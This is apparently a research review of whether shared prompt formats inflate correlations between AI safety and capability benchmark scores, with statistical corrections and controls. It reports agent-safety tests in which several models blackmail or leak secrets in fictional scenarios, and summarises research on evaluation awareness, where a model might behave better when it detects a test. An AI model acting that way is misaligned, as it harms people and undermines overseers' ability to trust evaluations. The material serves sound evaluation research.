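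adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) presented the work in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter, nostalgebraist, suggested reporting how much each benchmark's scores vary across models, because a correlation doesn't show this. The spread matters for formatting too. MACHIAVELLI scores hardly differed between models, so a formatting effect of a point or two could reorder the models there but not on a benchmark where they are far apart.

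Some safety scores are only weakly linked to capability, which leaves little to explain. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies.

### General ability

If general ability causes the correlations, a safety test should correlate with capability tests even when the formats differ. MT-Bench does. Models write free text for it and an LLM judge grades their replies, whereas eight of the twelve capability benchmarks are multiple choice and none uses a judge. The correlation is still 0.79. Ratings on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's earlier name, correlate with capability at 0.62. (Both tests reward good answers in general, so Ren and colleagues doubt that they measure safety at all.)

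TruthfulQA can be run as multiple choice or with models writing their own answers. The multiple-choice version correlates with capability at 0.81. For written answers, the correlation was 0.33 when GPT-4o judged only whether they were true, and 0.73 when the score also took into account whether they were informative. Judging only truth gives full marks to "I have no comment". Most of the drop from 0.81 to 0.33 therefore came from rewarding empty answers rather than from removing the multiple-choice options.

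*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks after giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. If the benchmarks had ranked models alike because some models were used to the common formats, equal practice should have weakened the agreement. It strengthened the agreement instead, because unequal practice had mostly been obscuring a general ability. The table of scores became almost "rank one", meaning that one number per model and one per benchmark nearly reproduce it.

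This result doesn't carry over easily to refusal tests, because fine-tuning a model on a refusal test would teach it to refuse.

### Scale

Larger models, trained with more compute, might score higher on both kinds of test. If so, safety scores should correlate with training compute, which no prompt template can change. In Ren and colleagues' data, the safety scores that correlate most strongly with capability have almost the same correlation with compute. A formatting effect shared by the capability and safety tests would tend to make the two correlations differ, so it can't have contributed much to the results for ETHICS, TruthfulQA or sycophancy. It could have contributed more to the results for jailbreaks, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, where the correlation with compute is much weaker than the correlation with capability, although the smaller number of models could also explain some of that difference.

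Kearns examined how much of the agreement among capability tests comes from model size, using the scores of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each task's scores from the logarithm of the number of parameters and correlated the prediction errors across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48. We would expect a drop like this if model size contributed to the agreement, but not from a formatting effect unrelated to size.

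Kearns also used factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores by a few hidden variables, or factors. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and Kearns considers it a proxy for size. That interpretation is a little strong, since size explained only 47% of the factor's variation. Before adding size to the analysis, Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship with ability, and the dominant factor split into two large ones (41% and 37%).

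Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, has two steps:

capability = effect of log(size) + remainder

transformed task score = weighted sum of capabilities + error specific to the task

The error term can capture the quirks of a single benchmark's format. Principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used, has no such term, so these quirks end up in the capability score. On tasks left out of the analysis, Kearns's model had an average squared prediction error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

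Even this statistical model can't separate ability from a formatting effect that all the tasks share. All 19 tasks are multiple choice, and none tests safety. The leaderboard ran some models with a chat template and others without one, so formatting may account for part of the remaining 0.48. Unreadable answers can't account for any of it, because the harness took the most probable letter as the answer.

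### Release date and safety training

In the comments on the LessWrong post, a reader, shash42, objected that more capable models tend to be newer and may also have received more safety training. A correlation across models would then reflect how the field has developed and be weak evidence about the benchmark. adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models, and suggested comparing only models trained with similar techniques.

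If safety training explains a correlation between safety and capability scores, base models shouldn't show it, because developers have not yet trained them to chat or to refuse. Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models and found that capability had a correlation of 0.70 with both ETHICS and multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and −0.66 with sycophancy. Safety training therefore can't be the main cause of these three correlations, and neither can role markers, since base models have no chat template. But something about chat training reversed the correlation with capability on two bias tests. On BBQ questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer, it was 0.31 for base models and −0.37 for chat models. On CrowS-Pairs, it was −0.32 for base models and 0.29 for chat models.

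If safety training explains the link, the link should also differ between developers. In an audit of benchmarks for the safety of AI agents, Wang and colleagues tested whether 40 models would commit blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding this behaviour was 0.71 for Anthropic's models and 0.59 for OpenAI's, but −0.90 for Qwen's and −1.00 for Mistral's, though each figure is based on only four to eight models. The differences between individual models are more convincing. Among three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini avoided the harmful act in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. A developer's models often share a chat template, so a benchmark's format could favour some developers over others, but the effect would have to be very large to produce an 80-point gap.

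Release date can also affect scores because newer models may have had more practice on the tested tasks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) describe developers who use knowledge of the tests when they train a model. They distinguish this from leaking the test questions and don't regard it as malpractice. To remove its effect, they fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing. Old and new models then had the same relationship between scale and MMLU accuracy, according to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Practice on a task includes practice with its usual format, so release date and formatting are not fully separate explanations. Newer models may handle MMLU's layout better and, for unrelated reasons, refuse more harmful requests.

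### Content and the choice of metric

If a correlation comes from the content of the questions, changing the content should change the correlation even when the format stays the same. BBQ allows a test of this because its questions have the same options and layout whether or not the passage contains the answer. Ren and colleagues found that BBQ's correlation with capability was 0.77 when the passage contained the answer and −0.37 when it didn't. The format might still affect the two kinds of question differently, for instance by discouraging models from choosing "can't tell", but a general advantage in multiple choice would not reverse the sign.

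The choice of metric can matter just as much. Ren and colleagues measured calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) in two ways on MMLU. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The other measure, which measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap on R-Judge, which has 571 records of agents' actions. Specificity is the share of harmless records that a model calls safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model calls unsafe. Across 20 models, MMLU correlated with balanced accuracy at 0.71 but with specificity at only 0.16. Both scores came from the same prompts and replies, so formatting can't explain the difference. Specificity depends heavily on how readily a model answers "unsafe",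 whereas a model must tell the two kinds of record apart to get a high balanced accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B called nearly everything unsafe, so its specificity was 4% and its balanced accuracy was 52%, about what guessing would achieve.

R-Judge's official metric, F1, correlated with MMLU at 0.76. However, a program that always answers "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. A researcher could therefore change whether R-Judge looks like a capability test by choosing a different metric, without changing its format.

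### Chance in small panels

A chance correlation should shrink towards zero as researchers add models, but one caused by a shared format should settle at a nonzero value if the new models are similar to the old ones.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation that almost disappeared when they included more models. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge correlated at −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour thus seemed more likely to carry out harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what two unrelated rankings would produce.

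Even 18 models is a small enough sample that leaving out one developer at a time moved the correlation from −0.22 to 0.39. Wang and colleagues calculated that a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is about 0.62 or more. Most false correlations that formatting might plausibly create are well below that. If a study with a dozen models reports a correlation of 0.4, chance is as good an explanation as formatting.

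### Capability scores from one protocol

The same audit offers a rare comparison of capability scores from mixed sources with scores measured through one harness. Wang and colleagues started with the MMLU and GPQA scores that developers had published, then replaced them with their own measurements on 500 MMLU questions without solved examples and on GPQA-Diamond with step-by-step reasoning.

To see how the benchmarks related to one another, the team extracted the first principal component of five scores: MMLU, GPQA and three agent-safety tests. MMLU's correlation with this component rose from 0.42 with the published scores to 0.74 with the new ones. The team had planned to trust their capability measure only if this correlation exceeded 0.6, so the published scores would have failed.

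Mixed formats seem to have hidden a relationship here instead of creating one. Developers' choices of prompt and scoring added noise to the published MMLU scores but didn't affect the safety scores, which Wang and colleagues had measured themselves. However, the new MMLU scores came from the same harness as the safety scores, and this shared method could explain some of the increase in correlation. Format was also not the only change, because the team used a sample of the MMLU questions and may have tested different versions of some models.

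The GPQA scores don't show the same pattern. Across the 18 models in the audit's main table, the published GPQA scores correlate with R-Judge specificity at about 0.48 and with balanced accuracy at about 0.57. With the team's own GPQA scores, which cover those models and two more, the correlations are about 0.07 and 0.49. This suggests that using a single protocol doesn't always strengthen a correlation. It doesn't establish that mixed sources inflated the correlations, because the two added models are unusual and could cause much of the drop.

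### Is coping with a format an ability?

A model may need ability to cope with a format, so formatting and ability may not be separate explanations. If a company asks a model for JSON and the model wraps it in a code fence that the company's software can't read, the model has failed at a task that people want done. On this view, formatting is a mediator between ability and the score, and removing its effect would remove part of the ability that the test should measure.

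Some evidence supports this. Scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, correlated with Ren and colleagues' capability score at 0.58. In the agent-safety audit, the share of valid outputs on InjecAgent correlated with capability at 0.55. A similar argument applies to safety. People who run an open model can leave out its role markers, and attackers can choose any format. If a model stops refusing under those conditions, it is less safe in practice, so a test that reveals this measures a real difference in safety.

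The opposing view is that most of these failures reflect unfamiliarity with a format, which depends on what a developer included in the training data. A small amount of help is often enough to remove them. In Westerhoff and colleagues' maths test, the solved example "What is 1+1?" rescued Qwen2.5-3B's score, though it can't have taught the model any maths. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) trained models on a single example from a benchmark and then used reinforcement learning on the remaining questions, without a separate training set. The models' rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, were quite different before this training and much closer afterwards. If equally able models differ in their familiarity with a format that a safety test and a capability test share, that familiarity is a common cause of the two scores.

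More capable models also don't always cope better with a change of format. Of the models Parupudi tested, the one that scored highest in the standard format was the most affected when the format changed.

Both views can be partly right, and an invented example shows how they combine. Let T be a model's ability and T′ its tendency to behave safely. The two are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. How well a model copes with the format adds the same amount to both scores. That amount is 0.3T + U, where U is familiarity that has nothing to do with ability and has a standard deviation of 3 points. Then:

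capability score = T + 0.3T + U = 1.3T + U

safety score = T′ + 0.3T + U

The covariance is 1.3 × 0.3 × 100 + 9 = 48, and the correlation is 48/√(178 × 118), or 0.33. Ability contributes 39 of the 48, and familiarity contributes the other 9.

How much of the 0.33 is misleading depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that will use the models in exactly this format can rely on both scores as they are. For a researcher who asks whether more capable models are more inclined to behave safely, the whole 0.33 is misleading, because T and T′ are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction, recommending ordinary testing to measure performance at deployment and equal preparation to measure what a model could achieve after adaptation.

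The safety benchmark is still flawed if formatting is a mediator, because ability raises the safety score in this example without making the model any more inclined to behave safely. Ren and colleagues warned about this problem. However, most of formatting's effect here is then part of ability's effect, and only the contribution from familiarity is an alternative explanation to ability. A partial correlation that perfectly removed ability would remove the 39 and leave the 9, while one that removed how well models cope with the format would remove both.

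## How to detect and correct a shared formatting effect

To measure a shared formatting effect, a tester can run every model in several formats on both the safety and capability tests, then check whether the two scores agree more closely when they come from the same format. This follows the logic of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, except that the tester assigns the formats instead of using the ones that came with the benchmarks. That control lets the tester measure the effect without first determining what else links safety and capability.

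### Same-format and cross-format covariance

Both tests have to work in every format. Messing requires that versions of a prompt keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method constant. Changes to the answer format or the amount of reasoning should be separate factors in the design, because they may alter what the test measures. On a refusal test, a tester can safely vary the layout, the labels and the position of the instructions. Forcing the model to pick a letter is riskier, because models then rarely refuse. A test such as BBQ already has answer options, so it can be run in more formats.

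Suppose that a tester gives an exam and a bias test to the same models in three answer formats. Each cell of this invented table is the covariance, across models, between the exam score in one format and the bias score in another:

| | Bias test, letter | Bias test, number | Bias test, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, letter | 48 | 24 | 15 |
| Exam, number | 22 | 55 | 17 |
| Exam, JSON | 14 | 16 | 35 |

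The three covariances on the diagonal, where both tests use the same format, average 46. The six where the formats differ average 18, a difference of 28. If scores on each test have a standard deviation of 12 points, dividing by 144 (12 × 12) gives correlations of 0.32 within a format and 0.13 across formats. The shared formatting effect therefore accounts for about 0.19 of the 0.32.

The score equation shows why this works. Let X_f be a model's interaction with format f on the exam, and X′_g its interaction with format g on the bias test. If run-to-run errors on the two tests are independent, the covariance in any cell is:

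Cov(T, T′) + Cov(X_f, X′_g) + Cov(T, X′_g) + Cov(X_f, T′)

The first term is the real relationship between the traits, and it is the same in every cell. The last two terms vary between cells, but each format appears equally often in the same-format average and the cross-format average, so these terms cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. That leaves:

D = average of Cov(X_f, X′_f) − average of Cov(X_f, X′_g) where f and g differ

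If a model's advantage in one format is unrelated to its advantage in the others, the second average is zero and D is the shared interaction. Unlike a correlation from a single format, this method doesn't require assuming that more capable models are no better at handling awkward formats.

D is too low when the formats resemble each other. In the table, the letter and number formats may suit the same models, which would explain why their cross-format covariances (24 and 22) are the highest. Any effect the formats share stays in the cross-format average, where it looks like a real relationship. A tester should therefore choose formats that differ in more than one respect.

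The cancellation is exact only for covariances, because correlations divide each cell by different standard deviations. It is therefore better to convert to correlations at the end. With two formats, D is half the covariance between the two tests' format gaps. The weak correlation of 0.27 between those gaps across the 14 models from 2023 was thus a small version of this check.

### How many models and formats

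A single correlation between a safety and a capability score is imprecise. The usual 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. An observed correlation of 0.33 gives these intervals:

| Independent models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 | −0.16 to 0.69 |
| 31 | −0.03 to 0.61 |
| 53 | 0.07 to 0.55 |

Related models provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models from 31 families. If the models within each family were nearly identical, the middle row would apply and the interval would include zero.

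More test questions do little to narrow these intervals. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how large benchmarks need to be, notes that the variance between systems is estimated with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of systems. A benchmark with 18 models therefore has 17 degrees of freedom, even if it has 10,000 questions.

Extra formats help detect a shared interaction because each one provides another check on whether a model's gains on the two tests are correlated. If the formats and models are unrelated, the correlation between the interactions has (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom for n models and k formats. With 18 models and two formats, chance will often produce correlations of up to about 0.47 in either direction. With six formats, that limit falls to about 0.21.

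Repeated runs make it possible to tell an interaction between model and format from random noise, which can't be done with one run per combination. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore used three runs per combination. *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of models across languages, had only one observation per combination, so it left its highest-order interaction out of the analysis. Calculating D doesn't require repeated runs, because independent noise in the two scores does not create covariance between them. A tester who also wants to measure the size of the interactions on each test does need them.

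Before running the full design, Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses the factors likely to vary. In a pilot with the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of judge model contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, while the wording of the judge's prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself and 12.4% in combination with the judge. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much and reduced it by another 5%. These figures concern the error in an average score, not a correlation, but they suggest that testers who use LLM judges should vary the judge before varying punctuation.

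### Resampling by family

To get an interval for D that allows for related models, a tester can resample whole families. Desai and colleagues did this 5,000 times for one of their statistics. For D, the steps are:

1. Draw as many families as there are in the data, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include every model from each family drawn.
3. Calculate D.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

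*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual evaluation, notes that ignoring model families makes the interval too narrow. Its regressions let the starting level and the rate of improvement with size vary by family.

It can be unclear which models to group together, because a developer may have trained its model on the outputs of another company's model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a program that infers models' ancestry from their replies. PhyloLM treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as that model's variant of the gene, then applies a formula for genetic distance. The paper's own measure of similarity ranked pairs of models differently from PhyloLM, so it makes sense to try more than one grouping.

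### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect if the explanation is right. The simplest one here is a sham format, where the tester runs the same format twice but labels the runs as different formats. D should then be near zero. If it isn't, something other than the format affected both tests, such as a server fault or a company updating its model between runs. Running the formats in random order makes this less likely.

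Another useful control is a trivial test, such as copying a given word into the required format, where the score depends on little except the format. If safety scores correlate with this test about as strongly as with the capability exam, ability is probably not the main reason they correlate with the exam. Weak models may fail even at copying, so the check is more convincing if every model can copy perfectly in at least one format.

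Finally, the tester can shuffle the format labels on the safety test, in the same way for all models, and recalculate the same-format average for every possible pairing. Five formats allow 120 pairings. If the true pairing gives the highest average, the p-value is 1/120, or 0.008. Three formats allow only six pairings, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.17.

### A crossed design in practice

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, has already used this kind of design. Evaluation awareness matters because a model might behave better when it is being watched. Researchers often look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to label each prompt as "evaluation" or "deployment". They usually train the probe on benchmark questions and real user requests, which also differ in format.

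To separate the two, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built all four combinations of context and format. Benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and the maths test GSM8K, and user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of the user requests as benchmark questions. The opening lines of dialogues from another test, MuTual, served as evaluation prompts in a casual format. The table shows the percentage of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B labelled as evaluation:

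| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines from a test | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The ordinary probe classifies the two kinds of prompt it was trained on almost perfectly, but the other two columns show that it detects format. Devbunova also included a negative control, in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user requests in an academic tone but kept their free form. The probe labelled almost none of these as evaluation, so formal language was not the cue. Length was not the cue either, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests.

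Checking the rewrites by hand proved important because DeepSeek-V3 had added stray answers to some of them. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the rewritten multiple-choice prompts as evaluation, so the error had hidden part of the format effect.

The second probe's success is less convincing. Both kinds of deployment prompt came from ShareGPT, so the probe may have learned to recognise what ShareGPT users ask about. It also labelled none of the prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although these are test prompts. Crossing format with context removed format as a confounder, but the source of the prompts remained one. A tester who crosses formats on safety and capability tests can avoid this problem by using the same questions in every format. The study also covers only one small model.

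### One protocol for every model

If D is clearly above zero, the tester needs to correct for the formatting effect. The most common precaution, giving every model the same template, removes the format's main effects but leaves the interactions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran 56 base models through the same harness and compared those trained before and after November 2023, adjusting for training compute. When the prompt listed the answer options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on the science test ARC and 11.4 on the common-sense test HellaSwag. When the harness instead compared the probabilities of the answers without listing them, the differences were about 1 point or less. Listing the options strongly favoured the newer models, even though every model got the same format. If newer models also refused more harmful requests for unrelated reasons, their refusal rates would correlate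 with their ARC and HellaSwag scores much more strongly when the prompt listed the options.

A single protocol is enough only if the two tests have no shared interaction, and the tester does not yet know whether they do.

### Averaging over templates

Averaging each model's score over several templates shrinks the interactions. If they are independent, k templates divide the interaction variance by k. Take the earlier example, with a trait variance of 1, an interaction variance of 0.5 that the tests fully share, and unrelated traits. The false correlation is then (0.5/k)/(1 + 0.5/k). The last column shows what happens if each model's interactions with different templates correlate at 0.5:

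| Templates | False correlation, unrelated templates | False correlation, similar templates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Testing with five unrelated templates removes most of the false correlation. With similar templates, the correlation never falls below 0.20, however many the tester adds. For example, ten differently worded prompts that all require a single letter as the answer may still lower the scores of the same models.

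The tester can use several templates and still have each model answer each question only once, by assigning each question to one template at random and using the same assignment for every model. The template-by-question effects that Sadrieh measured would largely average out over a long test.

A bad template can distort the average. Seleznyov and colleagues averaged the probabilities that eight open models gave to each answer in different formats. This significantly reduced the spread on four of the models but lowered accuracy, because one format sometimes did much worse than the rest. A majority vote limits such a format's influence. On GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases, and in nine of them by at least 44%. However, voting produces a new score for the combined answers rather than an average of the scores.

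*Format Sensitivity Index* found no format that was best for every model. The most successful, with markers around the answer, came first in only 12 of 28 combinations of model and task. But letting each model use its own best template can also be unfair, because it favors models whose scores vary a lot between formats. The best of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With the standard deviations that Seleznyov and colleagues measured, choosing the best of five formats would add about 1 point to GPT-4.1's score on a typical task and nearly 7 points to Qwen 2.5 7B's. If the same models are sensitive to format on both tests, this choice raises their scores on both and creates a new false correlation.

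Choosing the template on one half of the questions and scoring the model on the other half removes the part of this gain that is luck, but not the part that comes from a real interaction between the model and the template. On a safety test, the template with the best score is also a strange choice, since an attacker would look for the one with the worst.

### Using different formats for the two tests

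A correction that takes less compute is to measure capability in one format and safety in another. The false correlation disappears if the interactions in the two formats are unrelated. It is best to also swap the formats and average the results, because the mixed terms cancel only across a balanced set of pairs.

This removes inflation but not dilution. In the example, the interactions still make up a third of the variance of each score, so a true correlation of 0.6 would measure as 0.40. Psychologists correct for dilution by dividing by the reliability of the scores:

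corrected r = cross-format r / √(reliability of capability × reliability of safety)

Here, a test's reliability is the correlation between its scores in two different formats. In the example, this is 1/1.5, or 0.67, for both tests, and dividing 0.40 by 0.67 gives the original 0.6. With few models, the reliability estimates are uncertain, and the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

Combining this method with averaging works better than using either alone. If a tester uses five templates for the exam and five unrelated ones for the safety test, the false correlation is zero, and a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.55 before any correction.

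### Factor models and mixed models

A factor model with a method factor describes each score as a weighted sum of a trait factor, a format factor and an error. All scores from one format share its format factor, so the correlation between the trait factors should be free of formatting effects. The model requires a design that measures each of several traits in several formats. Desai and colleagues note that existing benchmarks don't fit this design.

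Researchers can't reliably recover a format factor from ordinary leaderboards either. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fitted a general factor to Hugging Face's leaderboard, then added correlations between the parts of the scores that this factor didn't explain, one at a time, until the model fitted well. One of these correlations linked GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The paper suggests that both depend on retrieving and applying knowledge. But both are also multiple choice, and the statistics can't show which similarity explains the correlation. A factor labeled "format" could also be a proxy for model size, like the dominant factor that Kearns found.

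For a crossed design, a mixed model is usually more practical. It treats the models and formats as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each source contributes:

score = test mean + format effect + model effect + model-by-format effect + error

Each model has a model effect for capability and another for safety. The correlation between these effects across models is the corrected relationship between the two traits. Each combination of model and format also has an interaction effect for each trait, and the correlation between the interaction effects shows whether the formatting effect is shared. A single analysis estimates both correlations and gives an interval for each.

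This works only if the model effects are random. Messing treats models as fixed because testers choose their judges deliberately, so his analysis doesn't estimate a correlation across models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* criticises earlier studies for treating the question, instead of the AI system, as the thing being measured.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can analyse individual right and wrong answers instead of averages. In the standard version for such answers, a rise from 97% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 52%. This reduces the false interactions that appear when scores reach their ceiling.

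A mixed model can also include families. Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a model that estimates correlations across language families separately from correlations within them. In one example, two grammatical features correlated across families, but the data couldn't show whether they also correlated within families. Separating the two levels would be useful for AI models because the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail seemed to be positive at some developers and negative at others.

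The usual mixed model assumes that interactions are about equally large for every language model, but in Seleznyov and colleagues' results, the small models varied much more across formats than the large ones. A few sensitive models can then determine the estimated correlation between interactions. With only a few formats, the software may also return a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, which usually means that there isn't enough data.

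### Adjusting for unreadable answers

Another option is to adjust both scores statistically for how often each model follows the required format. If r_cs is the correlation between capability and safety, and r_cu and r_su are their correlations with the share of readable answers, the partial correlation is:

(r_cs − r_cu × r_su) / √[(1 − r_cu²)(1 − r_su²)]

Controlling for format compliance is correct only if following the format has nothing to do with ability or safety. Otherwise, it can weaken a real relationship. Suppose that ability improves safety, with a true correlation of 0.5, and that abler models also follow formats better, with a correlation of 0.9. Suppose also that the grader understands every reply, so formatting doesn't affect either score and there is nothing to correct. The share of replies in the required format then correlates with safety at 0.45, because both depend on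 ability. The partial correlation between ability and safety is (0.5 − 0.405)/√(0.19 × 0.7975), or 0.24, so the adjustment has removed about half of the real relationship.

Comparing each model with itself, as the regression in *Format Sensitivity Index* does, avoids most of this problem. A tester could use the regression's slope of about 82 points to estimate what each model would score if every reply were readable. For Phi-4's JSON answers, that gives 0.7 + 0.819 × 97.2, or about 80%. This estimate is plausible because the paper reports that the same model can score near chance with JSON and above 75% with another format. The method assumes the slope is the same for every model, so it would overcorrect a weak model that gets few of its readable answers right.

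Preventing unreadable answers is often better than dealing with them afterwards. *Format Sensitivity Index* recommends constrained decoding, in which software allows the model to write only text that fits the required structure. This works well for an exam, but on a safety test it could make it impossible for the model to write a refusal, which would change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

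### Training every model on the format

The most thorough correction is to give all models the same practice before testing them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned 56 models, each on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from benchmarks other than MMLU. The newer models' lead on MMLU fell from about 7 points to 0.5. The same training reduced their lead on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag to 1.4 and 0.9 points. Practice with the type of task was therefore enough, without questions from the test itself. On GSM8K, training on maths problems reduced a lead of 19 points to 0.5.

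They also tested the method on an advantage they had created by training copies of some older models on the task data. This training put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU. After both the copies and the originals received the training, the gap was 0.6 points.

Giving models equal practice on a task before testing them can strengthen correlations as well as weaken them. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 24 capability benchmarks, equal practice raised the average Kendall's τ between model rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. So correcting for formatting won't necessarily make a correlation smaller.

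The result depends on the training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that one small maths model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on which of four datasets it practised on. With the paper's own method, which needs no separate training set, accuracy varied by less than 1%. This method also almost eliminated the average 27-point advantage of specially trained maths models over their base model. Some of the special training may have taught real skills that the base model then learned during practice, so similar scores afterwards don't prove that the original difference came only from familiarity with the task.

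Training models on a test's format beforehand is much riskier when the test measures safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behaviour even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up caused surprising variation in safety results. Training every model on the format of a refusal test might therefore change how often each one refuses, and by different amounts.

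Correcting only one of the two sets of scores is enough. If training removes the interactions from the capability scores, the interactions in the safety scores have nothing to correlate with. The tester can train copies of the models for the capability test and run the safety test on the originals. This requires access to the models' weights or a company's fine-tuning service, so it isn't possible for every commercial model. For the others, a few solved examples in the capability test's prompt provide a weaker form of practice.

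### What to publish

Readers can check for a shared formatting effect only if the tester publishes enough detail. A report that correlates safety and capability scores should include:

- the exact prompts, system prompts, chat templates and answer formats, with the number of tokens in each prompt;
- every model's score on both tests in every format, including the formats that did badly;
- the share of unreadable answers and refusals for each model and format, and the rule for scoring them;
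- the judge model and its full prompt, if there was one;
- the same-format and cross-format covariances, with an interval from resampling model families;
- the results of the negative controls;
- the models' replies, so that others can score them again with a different rule.
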